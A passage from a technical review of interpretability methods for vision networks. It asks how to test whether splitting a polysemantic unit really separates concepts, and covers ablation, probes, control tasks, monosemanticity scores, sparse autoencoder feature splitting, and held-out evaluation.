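Any split that gives parts opposite signs can do this, whether or not it separates concepts. DUNE's activations are partly negative, so setting *s* = 0 is a stronger intervention on DUNE than on the original units. When Bağcı and colleagues switched off everything with positive attribution, they removed 69.1% of targets with DUNE and 18.9% with the original units, and the stronger intervention may explain some of that gap. The table above is fairer because it compares similar removal rates, but the original units reached theirs only when pushed to fixed values below zero, which is a cruder change. Steering the parts of a random split would be a useful control, but the steering comparison includes only the original units and the four autoencoders.

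The share of targets an intervention removes means little unless we also know how many other objects the model still mentions. Raising the parts related to a target, such as a cake, to their maximum should make the model more likely to mention it. But raising the parts that accounted for 40% of the attribution removed 79% of the targets and left only 14% of the other objects, so the intervention had evidently ruined the descriptions. With the smallest set of parts, switching them off removed 10.8% of the targets and raising them to half their maximum removed 10.3%, so the direction of the change hardly mattered.

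Retention also doesn't measure whether the model invents objects. In one published example, suppressing the dog-related parts replaced the dog in the description with a bird. In another, a pizza became a flatbread with the same green and red toppings, and in a third, a maroon and yellow train became a tractor of the same colours. The interventions seem to have changed what the model called the object while leaving much of its appearance intact.

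The procedure chooses parts by their effect on the answer to a question, not by what their top images show, so it doesn't test whether a part labelled "cake" affects descriptions of cakes. To test that, one would choose parts by their labels and then suppress them.

### Whether selective units matter to the network

Before anyone steered the parts of a split unit, researchers had asked whether networks need selective units at all. Leavitt and Morcos argued that removing units from a finished network can't answer this, because training had already made the network rely on them. They changed the training instead. Their selectivity index is essentially the CCMAS measure that Gale and colleagues criticised, calculated for the class that excites a unit most. They added it to the quantity that training minimises:

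loss = classification error − *α* × average selectivity

A negative *α* penalises selectivity, and a positive *α* rewards it. Penalising it did surprisingly little harm:

| Network and dataset | Reduction in selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | +2 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | No detectable change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | None |
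| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 20 times | About −2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | About −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest strength tested. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell from about 52% to about 25% at the largest strength.

A network penalized for selectivity in single units could shift that selectivity to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not merely shifted their selectivity to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same whatever the penalty, so selectivity remained available across units even when single units showed less of it.

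Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) later found, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, that the effect of penalizing selectivity depends on when the penalty begins. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured selectivity after every epoch, or pass through the training data. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty on those layers lowered the final accuracy if it was applied from the start, but had little effect if it began after the first epoch or later. When they applied the penalty from the start but lifted it after a few epochs, the network recovered slowly, over more than 20 further epochs.

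Removing the most selective channels from the early and middle layers of a trained network did less damage than removing channels at random. Selective channels in these layers may be left over from crude shortcuts that the network used at the beginning of training. In the last block of layers, removing the most selective channels did more damage than removing channels at random, and selective channels remained important throughout training.

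In the early and middle layers, a part's selectivity is therefore poor evidence of its importance. It is better evidence near the output, where Hesse and colleagues split their channels and Bağcı and colleagues ran their main comparison. Even there, the evidence concerns groups of channels that favour particular classes. A part that responds to fur would score low on the selectivity index because many classes have fur, but the network might still depend on it heavily. Leavitt and Morcos showed only that a network can learn to work with less selectivity. A network that has already learned to use a selective part may still need it, and the only way to find out is to remove the part from that network.

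## Training probes to read the concepts

Removing a part shows how later layers use it, but not whether other units carry the same information. Probes (simple classifiers trained on the network's activations) can show this without changing the network. If a part stands for clocks, a probe given only that part's activation should tell images with clocks from images without them, but do no better than chance at detecting cauliflowers. Researchers can then train the same kind of probe on the other part, the original unit or the whole layer, and compare the accuracies.

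### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds a constant, and predicts that the concept is present if

*v*·*z* + *b* > 0

Here *z* is the list of activations, and the weights *v* and the constant *b* are learned in training. In early work that O'Mahony and colleagues describe, Alain and Bengio fitted a linear classifier to each layer of a network to predict the class labels. This requires a class label for every training image.

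Kim and colleagues extended the idea from classes to concepts in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find a direction for stripes, their method trains a linear classifier to distinguish photographs of striped objects from random photographs. The boundary between the two sets is where *v*·*z* + *b* = 0. Moving along the boundary doesn't change *v*·*z*, so *v* is at right angles to it. This *v* is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Finding a CAV requires no class labels, but someone has to collect examples of each concept.

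Unlike CAVs, the concept vectors of O'Mahony and colleagues are averages of the activations for one group of images, computed without counterexamples. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of (5, 5) on every clock and (1, 5) on everything else. The average for clocks gives both units equal weight, while a CAV can give the second unit zero weight because its activation is the same for clocks and everything else.

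A probe that receives only one unit can learn only a threshold and which side of it means "clock". On a test set that is half clocks, its accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of other images on which the unit does not fire. The earlier clock part, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, would score 94.5%, although only 8% of its firings over all of ImageNet were on clocks. A probe on one part therefore adds little to the detection measures and is useful mainly for comparisons.

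### Five accuracies

A test set might contain 100 clocks, 50 cauliflowers and 50 images of neither. The cauliflowers are necessary because without them the original unit could do as well as a perfect clock part. But they also allow a probe on a perfect cauliflower part to score 75%. That part doesn't activate on clocks, so the probe could treat low activation as a sign of a clock and classify all the clocks and cauliflowers correctly. To prevent this, probes on single units should count only high activation as evidence of a clock.

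Here is an invented set of results:

| What the probe receives | Accuracy for clocks |
|---|---|
| Part 1, the supposed clock part | 90% |
| Part 2, the supposed cauliflower part | 53% |
| Original unit | 72% |
| Whole layer, with the two parts in place of the original unit | 98% |
| The same layer without part 1 | 96% |

Part 1 does 18 points better than the original unit, so the split has made clocks easier to distinguish from other things. A half-and-half split would show no improvement.

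The 37-point gap between the parts means part 1 received most of the unit's information about clocks. Part 2's 53% is consistent with guessing, since accuracy from guessing on 200 images has a standard error of about 3.5 points. But a gap alone doesn't show that the split separated concepts, because there would also be one if part 1 were a full copy of the unit and part 2 had no weights. They would then score 72% and 50%.

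The probe on the whole layer scores 8 points higher than the probe on part 1, so other units have information about clocks that part 1 lacks. Leaving part 1 out of the layer lowers the score by only 2 points, so those units can replace nearly all of the information it supplies. We would expect this if many units share the concept. The result is evidence against any claim that the network represents clocks only in part 1, but not against the split itself.

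The test then has to be repeated for cauliflowers, where part 1 should be near chance and part 2 should beat the original unit.

For the last row of the table, the original unit has to be left out along with part 1, or a probe could recover part 1 by subtracting part 2 from the unit. The probe also has to be retrained without part 1. Otherwise its accuracy may fall because it was trained to rely on part 1, even if other units could replace part 1.

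In a related comparison from 2026, Filus and Pokuciński trained linear probes to recognise the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet, first from a vision model's own features and then from sparse autoencoder entries. For DINOv3, accuracy was 93.1% with the original features and between 89.8% and 92.4% with the entries, so the autoencoders had kept most of the class information. For CLIP, accuracy fell from 89.8% to as low as 56.5%. An exact split can't lose information, because a probe can add the parts back together.

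They then set the entries with the largest probe weights for a class to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on that class. Across the 18 DINOv3 autoencoders, the loss from removing one entry correlated strongly with the average Tversky score (0.84) and the average MonoSemanticity score (0.88). They describe zeroing the entries but not retraining the probe, so the loss measures how much the probe relied on an entry, not whether the remaining entries also contained information about the class.

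### Why the preceding layer can't test a split

It is tempting to train a probe on the layer before the split unit, since that is where the parts get their inputs. But in an explicit split each part is a linear function of that layer. If *q* is the list of the preceding layer's outputs, part 1 computes *u*·*q* + *c* for some weights *u* and constant *c*. A linear probe on part 1, with weight *α* and constant *β*, then computes

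*α*(*u*·*q* + *c*) + *β* = (*αu*)·*q* + (*αc* + *β*)

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the preceding layer. Such a probe can therefore reproduce anything a linear probe reads from part 1, whether or not anyone has split the unit. (This holds for values before any ReLU and, in a convolutional layer, for sums over positions but not for maxima.)

In the invented unit with weights (2, 1, 2, 1), a clock has inputs (3, 2, 0, 0) and a cauliflower has inputs (0, 0, 3, 2). A probe on these inputs with weights (2, 1, 0, 0) gives 8 for the clock and 0 for the cauliflower. The probe gives the same results even if the split assigns half of every weight to each part, in which case each part responds equally to both objects.

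Probing the preceding layer is more useful before a split. If a well-trained linear probe can't detect clocks there, no way of splitting the unit's weights will produce a part that detects them well. A successful probe doesn't guarantee a successful split, because a split can only divide the weights the unit already has.

The same algebra can undermine the last row of the table. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer computes 2,048 channels from only 512 inputs. Before the ReLU, the other channels may contain enough information to recover all 512 inputs, in which case a linear probe could rebuild part 1 exactly. Leaving out part 1 would then make no difference, even if the split were good.

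### The concept or something that accompanies it

The main objection to probing is that a probe may learn something that usually accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. For example, a probe trained on photographs of clocks may detect bedside tables instead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the high dimensionality of activations makes such spurious correlations a considerable risk.

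Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how serious the problem is in ResNet-50. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, each on 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, but this proves little, because in 99 or more dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 100 points, however they are labelled. The probed layer has about 100,000 values per image at the usual image size.

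The probes averaged 81% accuracy on new images, where chance is 50%. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then trained a second set of probes without any examples of the object. For horses, for example, they collected 50 images that the first probe had mistaken for horses, and trained a new probe to tell these from other images without horses. The second set averaged 74% accuracy when tested on the real concepts. The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for sinks and toilets.

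They conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because the first probe chose the training images for the second. Suppose the first probe had learned the horse direction perfectly, and its mistakes were images that happened to lie far along that direction. A second probe trained on those mistakes would find much the same direction, even though its training images included no horses.

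Their visualisations are better evidence on this point. Synthetic images for the car probe contained vegetation and stretches of road, and the building probe often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky. The probes did partly capture the intended concepts, though. Moving activations along the dog direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an irrelevant direction.

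For a split, the objection affects the five accuracies differently. A probe on one part can't combine other units to detect bedside tables, so if it relies on tables, the part itself responds to tables. A probe on the whole layer can detect tables even if part 1 responds to every clock and nothing else. The 96% accuracy without part 1 might therefore come largely from tables, and the 2-point loss would then understate how much the layer depends on part 1 to detect clocks themselves.

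### Random labels as a control

A different worry is that a powerful probe may do most of the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed to measure this by training the same probe on meaningless labels. They worked with ELMo, a language model, and probes that predicted parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control:

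| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could learn random tags nearly as well.

Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since memory is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random network replaced the trained one, so that accuracy depends on the network's activations as well as on the probe.

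Images need a different control because photographs don't recur as words do. If every photograph had its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on new photographs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests an alternative. Its probes predict whether a language model will answer correctly, but they could succeed just by detecting a state's position in the model's reasoning. One of its controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

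To test whether a clock probe is detecting bedside tables instead, one could shuffle the clock labels among images with tables, and separately among images without them. A probe that detects only tables would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels, while one that detects clocks would do worse on the shuffled ones. This test works only if someone has thought of the co-occurring object and labelled it, and only if some images show a table without a clock.

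An ordinary control task can't rule out that a probe trained to detect clocks is reading tables instead. If clocks and tables often appear together, such a probe could be accurate on clocks and very inaccurate on random labels, which would make it highly selective. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that it does.

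### Limiting the probe to a few units

Sparse probing restricts a probe to a few units. If the best three units give nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer, the concept is concentrated in those units. The restriction also stops a probe from rebuilding a missing part from hundreds of others.

Probing every pair of units can take a lot of compute, since a layer of 2,048 units has about 2.1 million pairs. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025), which uses sparse probing on language models, calls probing experiments time-consuming. In practice, one would choose candidate units first and then test combinations of those.

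Some evidence from vision models suggests that restricting a probe helps with correlates too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes aligned better with their concepts when each channel had the same weight at every position, which prevents a probe from treating the upper corners differently. Training probes to match the object's outline also helped, but this requires outlines as well as labels.

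### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, combined several of these comparisons into one number. Their probe is a decision tree, which classifies an input by comparing one unit at a time with a threshold. Let *A*₀ be the accuracy of the best single unit, and *A*₁ the accuracy of the best single unit that remains after removing it. Then

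local = 2(*A*₀ − *A*₁)

global = 1 − average gain over *A*₀ as the tree uses more units

score = *A*₀ × (local + global) / 2

The local term is high if no other unit can replace the best one, and the global term is high if adding units barely helps. For several concepts, the final score is the average. In one example from a language model, *A*₀ was 0.75, the local term 0.10 and the global term 0.79, which gives 0.75 × 0.445 = 0.33. (The paper reports 0.34, presumably from unrounded values.)

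Härle and colleagues tested the score on language models, with concepts such as toxicity and Shakespearean style. The best entry in an ordinary sparse autoencoder had an average accuracy of 70%, but removing it barely lowered accuracy because another entry did almost as well. The average score was 0.27, and it rose to 0.52 when they trained autoencoders with concept labels.

A few extreme cases show what the score would mean for a split. Suppose the test images for clocks include no cauliflowers:

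| Situation | *A*₀ | *A*₁ | Local | Global | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a perfect clock part carries clocks | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only an unsplit clock-and-cauliflower unit carries clocks | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forty units each carry clocks perfectly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No unit carries clocks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The unsplit unit gets a perfect score because the formula measures whether a concept needs only one unit, not whether a unit responds to only one concept. In the third case, a perfect clock part would score only 0.5 because the network has other good clock units. A concept can score 0.25 even if no unit carries any information about it. The ordinary autoencoders' 0.27 is close to that, although their 70% accuracy shows that their entries did carry some information. Reporting separate accuracies for the two concepts, with examples of each included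 among the counterexamples for the other, is a better way to judge a split.

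## Whether class labels can stand in for concepts, and how finely to split

Hesse and colleagues use only the ImageNet class of each photograph to find polysemantic channels, divide their weights and check the result. Class labels are a reasonable choice because they come with the dataset, they cover every image, and nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. Marking every texture and object part in 50,000 photographs would take far more work, and annotators would often disagree.

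A class combines several concepts, and a single concept such as fur appears in dozens of classes. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they define polysemanticity using class labels, and suggest that their method may therefore work better in later layers, where concepts are more semantically meaningful. An early-layer unit that responds to diagonal edges, for example, would not correspond to any one class.

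### Parts that respond to the background

Suppose again that digital clocks nearly always stand on bedside tables, and that cauliflowers nearly always grow in fields. A supposed clock part could then respond to any of three things:

| What the part responds to | Clock on a bedside table | Cauliflower in a field | Clock on a station wall | Bedside table, no clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
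| Tables | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Digits and tables | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

If the dataset has only the first two kinds of photograph, no check that uses only classes can tell the three parts apart.

If one part responds only to tables and the other responds to soil, the split has still separated two concepts and only the names are wrong. The part in the last row is a worse failure because it is still polysemantic. Hesse and colleagues' rule would produce such a part whenever a channel responds to both digits and tables, because the rule gives part 1 every input that contributes mainly on clock images, whether that input carries digits or tables.

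Splitting without class labels doesn't automatically solve this. Bağcı and colleagues cluster contribution vectors, so inputs that always contribute together will end up in the same cluster. Working on patches reduces this problem somewhat, because a patch of tabletop and a patch of clock can land in different clusters. In the later layers of a vision transformer, though, each patch also carries information about the rest of the image. Bağcı and colleagues note that the choice of images determines which concepts the method can find. Adding photographs of clocks on station walls might let it separate digits from tables.

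### One concept in two classes

The opposite mistake is to split a channel that responds to one concept shared by two classes. For example, a hypothetical channel for dogs' heads has three inputs, for muzzles, floppy ears and pointed ears. The inputs contribute 1, 7 and 0 on spaniels, and 1, 0 and 7 on huskies. The cosine between these lists is 0.02, far below Hesse and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, so the channel counts as polysemantic. Their rule would give the spaniel part the muzzle and floppy-ear inputs. That part would have 100% of the original channel's response on spaniels and 12.5% on huskies, which looks like a good split even though most people would say the original channel already stood for one concept.

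To see how often this might happen, Hesse and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with breeds of dog under "dog" and dogs under broader groups of animals. For every pair of classes that shared a relevant channel, they plotted the pair's WordNet path similarity against its cosine. Path similarity falls as the number of steps between two words grows. It is usually defined as 1 divided by one more than the number of steps, so two breeds directly under the same heading score 1/3. Almost all the pairs with a cosine below 0.5 had very low path similarity.

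This makes it unlikely that many of the channels they split were dog-breed cases, but it doesn't show that those channels responded to two visual concepts. Hesse and colleagues use closeness in WordNet as a proxy for similarity of meaning, and similarity of meaning as a proxy for similarity of appearance. Either proxy can fail. The neuron that Dreyer and colleagues found, which seems to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, would pass the WordNet check because "windmill" and "dog" are far apart in meaning. Even a perfect measure of how alike two classes look would apply to whole photographs, not to the feature that a particular channel responds to.

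The comparison is also weaker than it sounds because most pairs of ImageNet classes are barely related. About 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so two classes chosen at random are both dogs only about 1.4% of the time. Low similarity below the threshold is therefore informative only if pairs above it are noticeably more similar. Hesse and colleagues also used this plot to choose the threshold, so the plot can't independently test it. Nor can the comparison show whether the channel responds to objects or their backgrounds, because "digital clock" and "cauliflower" are equally far apart in WordNet whether the channel responds to clocks or to the tables under them.

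### Labelling concepts directly

A more direct solution is to use images in which people have labelled the concepts themselves. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used the object labels in COCO and the bird photographs in CUB, which are labelled for 312 attributes such as the colour or pattern of a particular body part. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, with between 128 and 4,096 entries, on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2. They then matched each attribute to the entry, or group of up to three entries, that had the highest F1 score for it, counting a group as active if any of its entries was.

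Agreement with concept labels can still come from backgrounds. An entry that responds to open water might match an attribute that mostly seabirds have. Klotz and colleagues therefore had an image-editing model produce pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast, and checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. For COCO, the model removed an object and kept the rest of the scene. An entry for open water won't change when only the bird does. Their score is

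score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

where the change is 1 if the matched entries switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 otherwise. A perfect autoencoder would score 2 on the birds and 1 on COCO, where nothing is added.

The matching and editing scores often diverged. On the birds, TopK, a common type of autoencoder, kept improving at matching the labels up to 2,048 entries, but its response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved with size and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 entries, while three of the four autoencoder types responded less well to edits at the largest sizes. Across all the autoencoders, the two scores were positively correlated on the birds, but on COCO the correlation was near zero for groups of entries and negative for single entries. Klotz and colleagues recommend choosing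 a moderate dictionary size and using both scores.

Given these results, simply replacing class labels with concept labels is risky. A bigger dictionary has more entries that could match each attribute, so some will match for the wrong reason. Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, which corrects for chance matches, but a trained entry for open water still matches seabirds because the two often appear in the same images.

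Klotz and colleagues motivate the use of groups with the example of "striped belly", which an autoencoder might represent with one entry for stripes and another for bellies. But a group that is active whenever either entry is active would fire on every visible belly, striped or not. Grouping this way works better when the entries stand for different kinds of the same thing, such as spaniels and huskies for "dog".

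### Building images from known objects

Researchers can also avoid labelling images by constructing them. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) made twelve datasets of 2,000 collages, each showing four objects from a fixed set of 9 to 20, such as different gems. They ran the collages through a vision model and trained autoencoders on its activations, with as many entries as the set had objects. For each object, they found the entry and threshold that best predicted whether it was in the picture. TopK autoencoders averaged 81% to 83% accuracy across four vision models. Archetypal autoencoders, whose entries have to be mixtures of real activations, averaged 95% to 96%.

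The 81% is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "absent" can score almost as high. If each collage shows 4 objects, that answer is right 80% of the time for a dataset with 20 objects and 56% of the time for one with 9. If the twelve datasets were spread evenly between 9 and 20 objects, it would average 71%. The archetypal autoencoders score well above 80%.

Collages nearly solve the background problem, because objects chosen at random don't have usual surroundings. But they are much simpler than photographs, as Klotz and colleagues point out. An entry that responded to the colour red in several different gems would count as an error, although red is a valid concept. Since the autoencoders get the right number of entries in advance, the benchmark can't test whether a method would find that number by itself.

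### Letting a language model name the concept

A third alternative needs no list of concepts. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (September 2026) adapted a test from research on language models in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a vision-language model describe every square. They then gave a language model the descriptions and activations for each square of five images that strongly activated an autoencoder entry, and had it guess what the entry responded to. The language model used this guess to predict the activations for five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The entry's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

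They tested three types of autoencoder on three vision models and three datasets, and no average score reached 0.5. They also computed the MonoSemanticity score, which is based on image similarity. Averaging each type's results over the nine combinations gives:

| Autoencoder | Prediction score | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.35 | 0.006 |

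The matching-pursuit autoencoders came first on one measure but had the lowest MonoSemanticity score in all nine combinations. Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between the two scores, or between either score and the standard measures of an autoencoder's structure.

It's hard to know which score to believe. In a survey of 16 people, the language model's scores on 14 images correlated with people's scores at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, and the survey covered only two entries. The captions also lose visual detail, so a low score could mean either that an entry is polysemantic or that the captions omit what it responds to. Still, the disagreement between these measures is a good reason not to treat any one of them as the true standard for judging class labels.

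### One underwater concept or two

All these checks assume that someone has decided how broad a concept should be. O'Mahony and colleagues found that neuron 1 in their layer responds to underwater photographs. The number of concepts their clustering finds in it depends on a distance threshold that the user sets. A threshold between about 14 and 17 gives two concepts, scuba divers and general underwater scenes such as coral, while a higher threshold gives only one. They reported two concepts because they used a threshold of 15.

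For comparison, neuron 35's apples and sports scenes stay separate up to a distance of about 28. This suggests that separateness comes in degrees, and O'Mahony and colleagues propose that concepts may vary continuously. But the distances also depend on group size, because their method merges the groups whose union adds least to the variance within groups. Merging a group of 3 images with a group of 50 adds about a ninth as much as merging two groups of 50 whose centres are equally far apart. A rare concept will therefore be merged into a common one at a lower distance setting than an equally distinct common concept would.

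ImageNet has separate classes for "coral reef" and "scuba diver", so a class-based check would favour splitting the neuron in two. WordNet lists a coral reef as a geological formation and a scuba diver as a person, so Hesse and colleagues' comparison would also treat them as unrelated. But we can't tell from either fact whether the neuron responds to the divers themselves or to the blue water around them.

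Scores based on top images can't settle the number either, because they tend to favour finer splits. In the extreme case, each part responds to a single photograph and its images are perfectly alike. Measures that include the hit rate do penalise this, but they depend on which labels one uses. Suppose a neuron responds to 60 coral images and 40 diver images, and nothing else. Here is the F1 of the best single part for each label:

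| | "Underwater" | "Coral" | "Diver" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part for everything | 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| A coral part and a diver part | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who labelled the images "underwater" would conclude that the neuron should stay whole, while someone who labelled them "coral" and "diver" would conclude that it should be split. Klotz and colleagues avoid this conflict by using groups that let the two parts together match "underwater", and they acknowledge that the granularity of the annotations limits their results.

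### Splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

The same question arises when researchers choose how many entries a sparse autoencoder should have. In feature splitting, one entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower entries in a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a language-model example in which an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into entries for letters, digits and encoded characters. In a vision model, an underwater entry could similarly split into a coral entry and a diver entry.

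Feature absorption leaves a general entry with gaps. Suppose an autoencoder has an entry for dogs and another for Dalmatians. Training penalises or limits the number of active entries, so if the Dalmatian entry also carries the information that the animal is a dog, the dog entry can stay inactive on photographs of Dalmatians. If 10 of 100 dog photographs show Dalmatians, the dog entry then has a precision of 100% and a hit rate of 90%. Its top images would all be dogs, so they would not reveal the gap.

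A virtual split can produce a similar gap because it assigns each image to only one part. If divers have their own part, the images in it can't also belong to the part for underwater scenes.

Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of images that vary in colour (red, green or blue) and shape (circle, square or triangle). Six entries, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every image with two active at a time. Nine entries, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do so with one active. Training that rewards having few active entries therefore favours the nine, although most people would consider the six more basic.

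### Whether there is a right number

Some researchers have hoped that a large enough dictionary would recover the network's true features. On this view, the number of concepts is a fact about the network, and a split can have too few or too many parts. This view fits the idea of superposition, in which a network stores a definite set of directions. It is also appealing in practice because a method that finds the number of concepts from the data needs no arbitrary setting. Bağcı and colleagues' clustering finds the number this way, and it split one DINOv2 unit into two parts and another into four.

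If there is a right set of concepts, repeated runs of a method should find it. Fel and colleagues trained autoencoders on DINOv2 several times and compared the entries across runs, on a scale where 1 means identical. TopK autoencoders scored 0.54 and archetypal ones 0.93. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the archetypal autoencoders' stability to their shared starting point, which would make the runs similar even if the data didn't lead them to the same answer. Bağcı and colleagues report 92% similarity between three runs of their method, but much the same objection applies because the method has no random starting point and all three runs used the same data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the more basic problem that nobody can check whether a method has recovered the true concepts without access to them.

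Leask and colleagues tested on language models whether larger autoencoders find a complete set of basic units. They moved entries from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and found that some added information the smaller ones lacked. They also trained a second autoencoder on the entries of the first, and it broke many of them into simpler pieces. An entry for Einstein, for example, split into pieces that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger autoencoders were therefore more complete, but many of their entries weren't basic units. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether basic units exist, and advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

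The second view is easier to use when checking a split. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier confuses divers with coral needs two parts, while someone who wants to know whether it recognises underwater scenes needs one. Some splits are still better than others. If a researcher claims that one part stands for coral and the other for divers, removing the diver from a photograph and leaving the reef should deactivate the diver part and leave the coral part active. The claim can fail this test whatever the right number of concepts is, provided the researcher fixed the number before looking at the results.

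## What held-out images and chance baselines add

A split can score well because it separates two concepts, or because researchers built it to score well. If a method chooses parts that respond differently to certain images, finding that they respond differently to those same images proves little. Researchers usually guard against this by testing the split with something they didn't use to build it. This can be new photographs of the same classes, entirely new classes or datasets, or a separate criterion for judging the parts.

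Another precaution is a chance baseline, the score the same procedure gets when there is no real separation to find. Held-out images can't replace it, because some misleading scores are as high on new images as on the original ones.

### Tuning on nearly the reported score

Hesse and colleagues made their splits with ImageNet's training images and tested them on its validation images. The ResNet-50 had also been trained on those training images, so the validation images were new to both the network and the split.

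The criterion was not new. To choose *ρ*, the factor in their rule for deleting connections, Hesse and colleagues try different values on the training images and keep the one that maximises

mean of (|part 1| / |part 2|) over class-1 images + mean of (|part 2| / |part 1|) over class-2 images

where |part 1| is the sum of the absolute values of part 1's activation over all positions in the image. This is close to the relative activations that they report. Percentages of 90 and 10 give a ratio of 9, for example, while 95 and 5 give 19, so a search that raises the ratio also widens the gap between the percentages.

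One class can dominate the sum in this formula. A split with ratios of 10 and 10 scores 20, while one with ratios of 50 and 1 scores 51, even though a ratio of 1 means that both parts respond equally to the second class. This would show up in the published percentages, which cover the two classes separately.

How large a gap could this procedure produce by accident? Suppose that the two classes excite a unit in exactly the same way, apart from random variation between images. With *ρ* = 1, each earlier unit goes to whichever class it happened to contribute more to on average. On the images used for the split, part 1 would then respond more strongly to class 1 than to class 2, and the expected gap, as a share of the original activation, is

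(*σ* / *μ*) / √(π*n*)

Here *μ* is an earlier unit's average contribution, *σ* is its standard deviation from image to image, and *n* is the number of images per class. If *σ* equals *μ*, the gap is 18% with 10 images per class and 1.6% with 1,300, about the number per class in ImageNet's training set. On new images, the expected gap is zero. Hesse and colleagues report gaps of more than 120 percentage points, so chance differences like these could explain very little of them even without held-out images.

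The held-out result shows that the same earlier units carry the response to clocks in the training photographs and in new photographs from the same collection. The separation is also unlikely to depend on the network having memorised its training images. The result can't rule out a response to bedside tables, because they would appear in the validation photographs too. Photographs of clocks from a different collection would test that better.

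Hesse and colleagues picked the other thresholds by hand and say they focused on settings that "gave reasonable results". If they judged those results on the validation images, the images were not fully held out, though this is unlikely to explain much of such a large gap.

Bağcı and colleagues also tune *ρ* in DUNE, but they judge the parts by other measures and check how the search affects the coherence score. When they used one fixed *ρ* for all 673 split units, the score stayed between 61.9 and 64.5 for values from 0.05 to 0.95 and fell to 50.1 at *ρ* = 1. The automatic search averaged 62.7 in the same configuration, so it didn't inflate the score.

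Labels, like splits, need to be tested on held-out images. Oikarinen and colleagues advise evaluating a description of a unit on images that weren't used to generate it. Someone who names one part of a split neuron "cauliflower" after looking at its top nine images learns nothing more by confirming that those nine show cauliflowers.

### Holding out the criterion

Dreyer and colleagues did the opposite of Hesse and colleagues by holding out the criterion but not the images. They used contribution vectors to cluster the 100 images that most excite a neuron, then used CLIP to score the groups on those same images. If contribution vectors had nothing to do with what images look like, images in the same group would be no more alike under CLIP than images in different groups. Their main comparison is therefore not circular, but it doesn't show whether a new image, assigned to the nearest cluster,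 would resemble the images already there.

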